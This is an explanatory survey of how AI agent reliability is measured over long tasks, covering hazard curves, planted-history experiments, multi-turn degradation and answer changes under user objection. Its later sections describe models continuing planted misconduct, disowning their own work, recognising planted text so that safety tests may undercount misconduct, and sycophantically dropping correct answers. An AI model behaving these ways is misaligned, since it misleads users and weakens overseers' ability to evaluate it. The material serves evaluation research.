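Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with *k* of 1 or less, and any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curves could also come from tasks on which the hazard rises as the agent proceeds, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a *k* of 0.532.

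Errors in the recorded task lengths also lower *k*. If some tasks recorded as four hours really take one, agents will pass more of them than they would true four-hour tasks, and the curve will be too flat. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A rough correction under the Weibull curve cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 39% and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. Since the ratio of these horizons determines *k*, the correction raises *k* from about 0.5 to about 0.66. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, but its direction suggests that part of the apparent decline in hazard comes from mismeasured lengths.

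### Evidence from repeated runs

METR's data also show how often repeated attempts at the same task agree, which is evidence the curve leaves out. In the example above, 49% of attempts at two-hour tasks succeed. If the agent attempts each task twice, both attempts succeed on 35% of the tasks, because the successes are concentrated on the easy ones. Another agent could have the same 49% success rate if its risk of failure were the same on every two-hour task and fell as it worked through each one. Both of its attempts would then succeed on only 0.49 × 0.49, or 24%, of the tasks.

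Agents get the same result on repeated attempts at a task much more often than they would if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six independent attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

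Nguyen and Fithian checked this across 26 models. They treated attempts as independent, with a success probability that depended only on the model and the task's length. Under that assumption, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. This is strong evidence that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a particular model, though an agent could still become safer, or less safe, during each task.

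Zhao developed a way to test that too. If a task has a constant hazard and the agent completes it with probability *p*, two attempts both succeed with probability *p*², which is also the chance of completing a task twice as long with the same hazard. The share of two-hour tasks that the agent passes twice should therefore equal the share of four-hour tasks that it passes once. In the example, both are 35%. This holds for any number of task types, provided that the mix is the same at every length.

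If the hazard changes during a task, the two shares match at a different ratio of lengths, equal to 2 to the power 1/*k*, where *k* is now the shape within each task:

- a ratio of 2 means that the hazard is constant
- a ratio above 2 means that it declines (at *k* = 0.6 the ratio is 3.2)
- a ratio below 2 means that it rises

Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data. Attempts that start together might agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared technical fault, so he also ran a comparison limited to attempts from different batches. For GPT-5 in the older release, the estimates from separate batches give a ratio of 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.45). For Claude Opus 4.6, which appears only in the newer release, the ratio was 1.48 (1.21 to 2.07).

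No model had an interval entirely above 2, so the test found no evidence that agents become safer during a task. All five leading models in the older release had intervals entirely below 2, which suggests that the hazard rises. In the newer release, separate batches gave intervals below 2 for three of the five leading models Zhao could test. When he used all attempts but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval below 2.

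These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Attempts at the same task must be independent, and METR must not have repeated some kinds of task more often because of how the agent performed on them. The mix of difficulty must also be the same at every length. If long tasks are harder per hour than short ones, the ratio could fall below 2 even with a constant hazard on each task.

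Every survival reading of these data also assumes that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that continues for two more hours, but METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily again. Read as a survival curve, this would mean that an agent almost never fails between its second and thirtieth minute of work. A simpler explanation is that the 30-minute tasks in the suite happen to be about as hard for AI as the 2-minute ones.

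### Data that would separate the explanations

A direct test would require knowing the step at which each attempt failed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records this kind of information. It gives agents up to 20 steps and notes when each first makes a "claim", an action that ends its episode. Analysts can then estimate the hazard at each step by dividing the number of agents that claim at that step by the number still active.

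To answer METR's question, an evaluator would have to run each task many times and estimate its hazard separately. Recording the time of every failure would not be enough if the tasks were then combined. In the two-type example, the combined hazard would appear to fall from 0.5 to 0.23 in two hours, even though it would stay at 0.1 on the easy tasks and 0.9 on the hard ones. If agents really became safer as they proceeded, the hazard would fall within individual tasks. Formal tests for heterogeneity also use failure times from repeated runs of the same task.

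The exact point at which a software task failed is often hard to identify, since an agent can make a mistake and later fix it. Zhao instead proposes testing several lengths of the same task, which requires only pass or fail scores. For example, an evaluator could score an agent on the first hour of a project in one set of runs and on the first two hours in another. If the hazard is constant, an agent that completes the first hour 90% of the time should complete both hours 81% of the time. A clearly higher figure would show that the agent was less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, though the evaluator would need to check that the second hour's work was not just easier. In the same experiment, the evaluator could insert an error partway through some runs to measure how often the agent recovers.

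## Errors planted in a model's history

An evaluator can insert errors into a run to measure how they affect later steps, without waiting for the model to make them. A *planted history*, also called a prefill, is a set of earlier assistant turns that the evaluator has written or altered and shows to the model as its own. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used planted histories to find out why language models become less accurate on long tasks, even when every step is easy.

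### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word. It had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total that started at zero, and reply with only the new total. The model just had to repeat this step, which required no outside knowledge or planning.

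*Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updates its total correctly at that turn, even if the total was already wrong. For example, if the true total is 40, the model's total is 50 and the next number is 7, a reply of 57 counts as correct for turn accuracy.

The main test covered seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Google's Gemma 3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect at the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

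The first turn is slightly easier than the rest, because the total is still zero and the model only has to look up a number. But models were also nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

### The constant-accuracy formula

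Ord's constant-hazard model can also be written with steps in place of hours of human work. If a model completes each step correctly with the same probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing *t* steps without error is *p*ᵗ. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate, which Sinha and colleagues call its horizon length:

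*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives:

| Accuracy per step | Horizon length |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

As in Ord's model, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that a gain can look negligible on a short test but greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

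In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues let models reason at length and asked them to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Under the formula, those lengths correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. In a test of 1,000 separate steps, the two models would average 0.1 and 0.5 mistakes, so the test would probably not tell them apart.

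The results of the running-sum task do not fit the formula, because turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on. A model with 99% accuracy at every turn would take 69 turns for its accuracy over the whole task to fall below 50%, and Qwen3-32B took no more than 15. The shorter horizon alone does not prove that turn accuracy declined, since a constant turn accuracy of about 95.5% would give the same horizon.

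Differences in error rate between runs can't explain this fall in turn accuracy, although they could explain METR's declining hazard rates. Turn accuracy includes every run at every turn, so if each run had its own constant error rate, the average would stay level.

### Separating length from past errors

The two remaining explanations were that models might lose accuracy as the text they process gets longer, whatever it contains, or that they might become more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The two are hard to separate in ordinary runs because a longer conversation usually contains more errors.

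Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy after an error-free history is lower than at turn 1, the difference reflects length (and perhaps the larger totals that build up by turn 100), since there were no past errors to cause it. Length cannot explain a further drop at turn 100 as the planted error rate rises, because every history has 99 earlier turns.

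After an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level, and it fell further with each increase in the planted error rate. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop *self-conditioning*. It is a form of state dependence. Differences in difficulty between runs cannot produce it, because the tester chose the error rate.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the planted error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scale does not reduce self-conditioning, and in one caption they describe it as increasing with scale.

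Self-correction is unlikely to explain any of the measured decline. A model that noticed the planted errors and went back to the true total would fail that turn, because the scoring rule checks the change from the planted total. But the true total at turn 100 is the sum of 100 numbers, and the same kinds of model could not add more than about six numbers in one turn without writing out their working.

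Task accuracy cannot reveal self-conditioning, because it counts a run only until the first mistake, and before then the history contains no errors to influence the model. Qwen3-32B's short horizon therefore shows how soon it makes its first mistake, which depends on its entry probability. Self-conditioning affects how often it makes further mistakes.

### From a planted error rate to a long run

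Predicting a long run requires knowing how the chance of a mistake changes with the share of mistakes so far. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 2% of steps when its history is clean, and each extra percentage point of errors in its history adds half a point to that rate. If *r* is the share of past steps that were wrong, the chance of a mistake at the next step is:

2% + 0.5*r*

Over a long run, the average share of mistakes in the history settles where it equals the chance of a new mistake. If that chance is 2% with a clean history and rises by 0.5 points for each percentage point of mistakes in the history, the share settles at 4%, because 2% + 0.5 × 4% = 4%. A fresh-context test would measure only 2%, half the long-run rate. If each point of mistakes added 0.9 points instead of 0.5, the long-run rate would be 20%.

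If half the answers in a planted history were wrong, this model's error rate would be 2% + 0.5 × 50% = 27%. That measurement is correct, but the model would hardly ever produce such a history itself. To predict ordinary runs, an evaluator needs results from histories with around 4% of answers wrong. Those errors raise the model's error rate by only two points, so the effect takes many more samples to measure.

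The model in this example also violates the Markov assumption if its only states are "last step right" and "last step wrong", because its next step depends on the share of errors in the whole history.

### Thinking and shorter histories

The Qwen3 models can run in a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before replying. In this mode, they showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

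Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contains. Second, the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so the model works on each new turn more independently. The researchers also read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

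Asking ordinary models, in this case Gemma 3, to reason step by step did not stop them from losing accuracy as the planted error rate rose. This test was harder to interpret because the models stopped reasoning unless their earlier turns also contained reasoning, so the researchers had to generate that earlier reasoning artificially, including its mistakes. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the space available for text and sometimes contained new mistakes.

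Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns helped more, keeping it accurate for longer. This works for a running sum because the new total depends only on the previous total and the new number. The task therefore satisfies the Markov assumption, although the model's behaviour does not. An agent repairing a large program may need information from much earlier, so deleting its history could cause new errors.

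Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading another team's annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimated that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) were "similar to self-conditioning", in that the agent repeated a mistake or built later steps on it.

This is much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment. An agent may repeat a mistake because it has seen the mistake in its history, or because it cannot do that part of the task. The records also included only failures and left out runs in which an agent made an early mistake and recovered, so no one can calculate from them how often one mistake leads to another.

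### Tests on other tasks and newer models

Later studies planted errors in other kinds of work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at problems from eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the models' new attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to the earlier ones. The effect remained even when the models received outside feedback or correctly assessed the earlier attempts.

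*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) examines errors within individual long answers. Across more than 50 models, when 15% of an answer's earlier parts were wrong, only about half of the later parts were correct. This association has several possible causes. Some problems are harder than others, and the researchers scored each part by its position, so one omitted item could make everything after it count as wrong.

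Researchers tested whether past errors cause later ones on a simple task, replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). They took a model's own partial answer, corrupted some correct letters or fixed some incorrect ones, and had the model generate the next letter again. Corrupting letters made the next one less likely to be correct, and fixing them made it more likely, but by a smaller amount. The share of errors in the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. A Markov model that used only the latest letters would therefore miss most of the influence of past errors.

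Amit and colleagues estimated the effect of length by allowing for earlier errors, not by varying length directly. They estimated that length reduced the chance that the next letter was correct by about 43 percentage points. But 95% of this drop occurred within the first 67 letters, so length cannot explain much of any decline after that.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on newer commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were asked to solve 43 spatial reasoning problems, with or without incorrect answers planted as the model's earlier replies. The planted answers reduced accuracy by an average of 37%. All three models did worse, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed some thinking before answering. The protection that thinking gave the Qwen3 models may therefore not extend to other models and tasks.

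Nam and colleagues, by contrast, asked the same question again after the planted answer, so a model could repeat it. They tested seven smaller models on science questions with four options. After ten copies of the same wrong answer, between 75% and 99% of each model's wrong choices matched it. If the models had spread their wrong choices evenly over the three wrong options, only a third would have matched. The running-sum task requires a new total each turn, so copying an earlier one would rarely help or even look plausible. The errors there suggest a more general loss of accuracy.

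*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) again tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that injected text harmed a counter the model had to update at each step far more than it harmed the other processing at that step. Without injected text, the counter stayed accurate where the running sum had failed, probably because it only had to go up by one each time. An error rate measured on one task may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's error rate on another.

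### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Even a perfectly realistic planted error differs from a natural one, because a tester can plant an error anywhere, while models make most of their own mistakes on tasks they find difficult. After a natural mistake, the next step may go wrong because of the mistake or because the task is hard.

Suppose an evaluator has many recorded runs of a coding agent and restarts each from a chosen point, with or without an edit to the latest step. The results might be:

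| Latest step in the history | Chance that the next step is wrong |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2% |
| Correct, but replaced with a mistake | 10% |
| The agent's own mistake | 30% |
| The agent's own mistake, but corrected | 12% |

The rate is 10% after a planted mistake, but the true rate after a natural mistake is 30%. Correcting the natural mistakes lowers the rate to 12%, so the mistakes themselves account for 18 points. The remaining gap, between 12% and 2%, exists because the runs with natural mistakes involve harder tasks.

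A person deciding whether to stop the agent after a mistake needs the 30% conditional rate from ordinary use, while a developer deciding whether to remove mistakes from the agent's history needs the 18-point effect, neither of which can be worked out from the 10% alone.

Nam and colleagues trained models to ignore planted errors and found evidence that these errors differ from a model's own mistakes. The training improved accuracy after planted assistant errors by 43% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. They point out that a model's own wrong answer may mislead it, but the model may also be unable to solve the problem in the first place.

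### Models that recognise planted text

A planted history can also fail because the model recognises that it did not write the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability prefill awareness. It separates *detection*, in which the model correctly answers that someone else inserted the text, from *resistance*, in which the model's reply moves from the planted position back towards its usual one.

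Wang and colleagues wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They avoided harmful text because a model might reject it simply for being harmful, which would make planted errors hard to measure. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which the model chose the same option every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

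They then planted text that favoured the other option in the model's reasoning, the opening words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. After the model replied, they asked it whether all of its previous text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected planted reasoning in 34% of cases, a planted opening in 35% and a planted earlier turn in 9%. It never disowned text it had written.

The 9% figure is the most relevant to experiments like the running sum, which also plant complete earlier turns. Detection may be even harder there, since a bare number has no writing style. But the model had to answer immediately, and detection rose considerably when it could reason first or was given a description of how planting works. The reported rates therefore understate what the model can detect.

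Claude Opus 4.5 resisted planted earlier turns much more often than it detected them. In 28% of cases it returned to its usual preference without identifying the turn as planted, and in about another 5% it returned to that preference and also identified the planting. It followed the planted preference in the remaining cases, roughly 67% of the total. Among cases where it did not detect the planting, the figure was about 69%. An evaluator who discarded every detected case would therefore change the estimate by only two points, and would still be counting all the cases in which the model resisted without detecting the planting.

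The order of the questions also makes detection difficult to interpret. The model answered the preference question first, so a reversal could have been a clue that the earlier turn was planted. Wang and colleagues analysed the reasons Claude Opus 4.5 gave for detecting planted turns and found that about half mentioned a contradiction between the turn and the model's later answer. In those cases, the resistance may have led to the detection.

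Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. Having another model rewrite the planted text in that model's style made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to detect it but had little effect on resistance. Whether the text opposed Claude's usual preference had a large effect on resistance and a smaller one on detection.

### Planted misconduct

Safety researchers also use planted histories to study rare misconduct. In a continuation test, they show a model a record in which its earlier turns contain misaligned actions, and check whether it continues the misconduct. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such records, in 88% of cases it answered that it had not written the earlier turns.

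The 88% figure has no control, because the researchers had no comparable records of serious misconduct that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced. They therefore could not measure how often it would disown its own misconduct. This matters because models sometimes disown their own work. In a test with coding tasks, the later Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, including for most of its own successful runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, whoever had produced it. A model could similarly disown misconduct because it looks like something the model would not do.

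If a model stops because it recognises the record as planted, the test will underestimate how often it would continue misconduct it had started itself. But resistance alone does not show that the model recognised the record as planted. On questions about ethics and AI alignment, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted planted reasoning 87% of the time, compared with 49% on harmless preferences, but its ability to tell planted from genuine text fell almost to chance. It usually treated the planted text as its own error or as a leading question.

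### Which way the errors push the estimate

The main biases in persistence estimates do not all point in the same direction:

| Problem | Likely effect on estimated persistence |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the text as planted and rejects it | Too low |
| The planted position is one the model would never take | Too low |
| Planted errors fall on easy tasks, natural ones on hard tasks | Too low |
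| The planted history has far more errors than a natural one | Too high |
| The planted text has unusual formatting | Either |

Wang and colleagues found an example of the last problem in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. When Inspect reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added tags to GPT-5.2's messages. People reading the conversations in Inspect could not see the tags, but the tested model received them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence about who had written the text. Removing the tags shifted Claude Opus 4.5's rate of attribution by 24 percentage points on a set of chat conversations. On coding tasks, the rate shifted 9 points in the opposite direction, but that was only four of 47 conversations.

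There is some evidence that models persist less in planted errors when they know text may have been planted. Warning Claude Opus 4.5 that someone might have inserted text increased its resistance by 17 to 45 points. However, the warning also told the model not to let such text steer it, so part of the increase may come from the model following that instruction. In genuine conversations, the warning raised the rate at which the model departed from its own previous position, from 1% to 12% for complete earlier turns.

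### Better planted histories

The most natural history is one the model produced itself. An evaluator can collect runs in which the behaviour occurred, restart the model many times from the next step, and count how often the behaviour continues. Repeating the count with the behaviour corrected in a copy of each history shows how much the earlier behaviour contributes. Amit and colleagues made edits of this kind, so the model had written everything else in the history.

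If no suitable runs are available, the tester can imitate the model's style. Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the planted text five examples of the model's own answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. The model's resistance to following the text also fell, but by less, so low detection does not guarantee a realistic estimate.

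Controls can measure some of the remaining error. Unedited histories, sent through the same software as those with planted errors, should lead to the behaviour as often as in the original runs. If they don't, the replay itself has changed the result. Asking the model whether it wrote these unedited histories also shows how often it wrongly says it didn't. To find formatting problems, the evaluator has to inspect the exact text sent to the model, since the usual display may hide tags.

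Comparing planted histories with each other also helps. Sinha and colleagues planted both the error-free and the faulty histories, so any effect of planting would cancel out unless it differed between the two. It could differ if a model recognised mistakes as planted more easily than correct answers. This is a real possibility because some models tend to disown failed work.

Natural histories of rare behaviours may take too many steps to collect. If a behaviour starts once in every 10,000 steps, an evaluator would need about a million steps to observe 100 starts, enough to estimate a persistence of 80% with a standard error of four percentage points. The evaluator could instead test the planting method first on a more common behaviour, such as ordinary coding mistakes, and compare the planted and natural rates. The gap would give some indication of how far to trust the method on the rare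 behaviour, although a model may recognise planted misconduct more easily than a planted coding mistake.

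## Single-turn scores and the course of a conversation

Users often start with an incomplete request and add details as they go, and sometimes they object to the answer. A single-turn test supplies the whole request at once and ends with the first reply, so its score doesn't measure how the model handles added details or objections.

### Instructions split across messages

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces to test what happens when a model receives the same information gradually. In one school maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%, and the model must work out his profit. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate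 messages. The other five tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, table captions and summaries.

Fifteen models attempted 90 to 120 instructions per task under three conditions:

- the original instruction, in one message
- all the pieces as a list, in one message
- the pieces in sequence, with at most one new piece per message and a reply from the model each time

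In the third condition, GPT-4o mini simulated the user and selected which piece to reveal next. Each model made ten attempts at every instruction in every condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

On average, models scored 95.1% as high with the list as with the original instructions, but only 61% as high with the pieces in sequence. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from the original instructions, 86.5% from the list and 46% from the sequence.

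The list is a control for wording. Splitting an instruction means rephrasing it, and the new wording may be less clear or leave something out. The list lowered scores by only about 5%, so the other 34 points of the 39% drop come from giving the model the pieces one after another. Wording mattered more for three of the weaker models, which kept 86–92% of their score with the list.

Giving the model information in sequence still changes several things at once. The model has to reply before it has all the information, its own replies become part of the history, and the text gets longer. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full answer too early, guessed the missing details and then relied on their own wrong attempts. Repeating all the earlier pieces of information in every message recovered only some of the lost performance, so forgetting what the user wrote can't fully explain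 the loss.

The scoring also limits what anyone can infer about changes during a conversation. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, a conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so a model could fail twice and still get full marks. This favours the split conversations, which allow several attempts, so the drop may understate the real loss. Stopping at the first correct answer also means the scores can't include changes from right to wrong, and a failed conversation shows only that none of its attempts succeeded.

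### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues also used the ten attempts at each instruction to divide the drop into two parts. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on one instruction, roughly its best case. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instructions were split, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. In split conversations, a model's good and bad attempts at the same instruction were about 50 points apart on a scale of 0 to 100, so differences in difficulty between instructions can't explain the gap.

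On tasks with right and wrong answers, a small loss of aptitude means that models could usually still find the answer on a good run, but they may have found it much less often. If a model solves a problem in all ten attempts when it gets the whole instruction, and in five when it gets the instruction in pieces, its average score halves. Its aptitude stays at 100, because the 90th percentile is still a success, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. If it goes from eight successes to two, neither aptitude nor unreliability changes.

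### Newer models and changing requests

Some later work has reduced the drop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a breakdown in interaction between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They made the drop much smaller by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap caused by incomplete instructions. This result is based on five models and about 100 instructions per task.

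Without such measures, recent models still do worse. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user changes the request as well as completing it. The user could reveal a detail, revise one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to a related task (booking a restaurant after finding one). By the last message, the request always matched the original benchmark problem, so the researchers could check the final answer in the usual way. Each kind of change happened twice in a conversation. The scores for GPT 5.5 were:

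| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| User reveals details | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| User revises details | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| User switches task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three kinds of change | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

When details were revealed gradually, GPT 5.5 scored only 3 points lower on school maths but 19 points lower on web search. With all three kinds of change together, its school maths score fell by 18.5 points, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 16. The software column covers only 50 problems, so the apparent gain from revised details is two extra successes.

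After a switch of task, GPT 5.5 scored 65% on database queries. Restating the full current request in every message raised the score to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved from a single message. Failing to keep track of the request therefore caused part of the loss, but the rest remained even when every message contained the correct request.

A few of the largest drops reflect the test more than the models. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software repair, but it easily used up the 100 tool calls the researchers allowed per message. DeepSeek V3.2, which was allowed 200, scored 76% in both conditions.

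Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the original split-instruction test on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5. All five did worse when given the instruction's pieces in sequence, by 13.7 points (Luna) to 22.4 points (Qwen3-14B), so the drop persists in 2026 models.

It is harder to tell whether the loss has shrunk. GPT-4o lost 19 points in this test but 28 in the original, even though Li and colleagues counted only the final answer, which should make the loss larger. A smaller loss for a newer model in a different study is therefore weak evidence of progress. Within the same test, Luna lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o, which suggests a modest improvement.

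### Changes that cancel out

To find out how much the models' own replies contributed, Li and colleagues took the finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points. On tasks with right and wrong answers, however, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The result changed in 498 of the 1,924 conversations (26%), for a net gain of 108 successes.

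Shorter histories don't explain the effect. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacements as long as the original replies raised the score by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the single word. Chance probably explains some of the changes, though. In a related experiment that replaced one reply at a time, the researchers ran 60 of the edits three times each, and only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

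Two accuracy figures can't show exchanges of this kind. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a user objects to every answer, and 78% are correct afterwards. If *L* is the percentage of all answers that go from right to wrong, the two scores determine the rest of the table:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 80 − *L* | *L* | 80 |
| Wrong before | *L* − 2 | 22 − *L* | 20 |
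| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

No entry can be negative, so *L* must be between 2 and 22. This gives the smallest and largest possible flows:

| | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, share of all answers | 2% | 22% |
| Wrong to right, share of all answers | 0% | 20% |
| All changes | 2% | 42% |
| Chance that a right answer becomes wrong | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| Chance that a wrong answer becomes right | 0% | 100% |

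The Duncan and Davis bounds also apply here, with right answers in place of voters. A two-point drop in accuracy is consistent with both a model that almost never changes its answer and one that gives up more than a quarter of its right answers. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives a simpler hypothetical case, in which four of five verdicts change after an objection, two from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same.

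*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) compared nine models on single-turn and multi-turn versions of everyday tasks. In the multi-turn version of one task, the user asked for answers of at most five sentences, talked about other topics for several messages and then asked a question that invited a long reply. Accuracy fell from 76.4% in the single-turn version to 39.6% in the multi-turn version over 900 pairs, a net loss of about 332 correct answers.

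Myung also reports the result of McNemar's test, which compares the changes in the two directions. If *L* is now the number of pairs that went from right to wrong, and *G* the number that went from wrong to right, the test statistic is:

(|*L* − *G*| − 1)²/(*L* + *G*)

The statistic was 244.56 and *L* − *G* was 332, so *L* + *G* must have been 448, which means 390 losses and 58 gains. The same calculation gives 212 losses and no gains for choosing the right software tool, and 65 losses and 14 gains for extracting the details of a restaurant booking.

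These pairs link two versions of a task, which the models attempted in separate conversations. Models failed in the longer version on tasks they could do in the shorter one, so the history made a difference. The pairs don't show a model giving a right answer and later withdrawing it. An evaluator needs linked answers from the same conversation to show that.

### Counting changes in both directions

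*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) applies the same two-by-two table to models that review their own answers. The *harm rate*, *h*, is the share of right answers that become wrong, and the *recovery rate*, *r*, is the share of wrong answers that become right. If accuracy starts at *A*, it changes by:

(1 − *A*)*r* − *Ah*

With a harm rate of 5% and a recovery rate of 20%, a model that starts at 80% accuracy stays there, because 4% of all answers change from right to wrong and 4% change from wrong to right. At the same rates, a model that starts at 95% loses 3.75 points, because 4.75% of all answers become wrong and only 1% become right.

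Other studies measure what happens when a user objects, mainly to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to the answers. The objections ranged from a plain contradiction to a rebuttal with an invented citation. The answer went from wrong to right in 43.52% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%.

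Accuracy therefore rose by about 29 points, while 58% of the answers changed. Since 43.52% of answers went from wrong to right, at most 56.48% were right at first. The harm rate was therefore at least about 26%, because 14.66% of all answers went from right to wrong.

The recovery rate is harder to interpret because the objection to a wrong answer contained the correct one, which the model only had to adopt. The rate therefore doesn't show how often a model would correct itself after an objection that offered no alternative. Fanous and colleagues report that objections with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong, and that sycophantic behaviour had a persistence of 78.5%. That figure comes from a series of increasingly strong objections, so it isn't the chance that an answer would stay changed if the user stopped objecting.

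The number of changes can also depend heavily on the grader. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna on 400 questions. After the strongest objection, GPT-4o as grader found 46 changes from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by one question although 93 answers changed. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers, it found only 21 changes from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong.

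A separate automatic judge rated half of those 40 remaining changes acceptable, so Pulipaka and colleagues checked them by hand. In 11 of the 19 apparent changes from right to wrong, the model had kept a correct answer and the grader had marked it wrong because of its phrasing or format.

Random grading errors distort the flows much more than the accuracy figures. If a grader mislabels 5% of answers, an answer that never changes will appear to change about 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). These false changes are equally likely in both directions, so they tend to cancel out in a comparison of accuracy but add up in a count of changes.

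*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same test but focuses on changes from right to wrong. This is a reasonable measure of the harm an objection can do, but on its own it can't show whether objections raise or lower accuracy overall.

### Changing sides more than once

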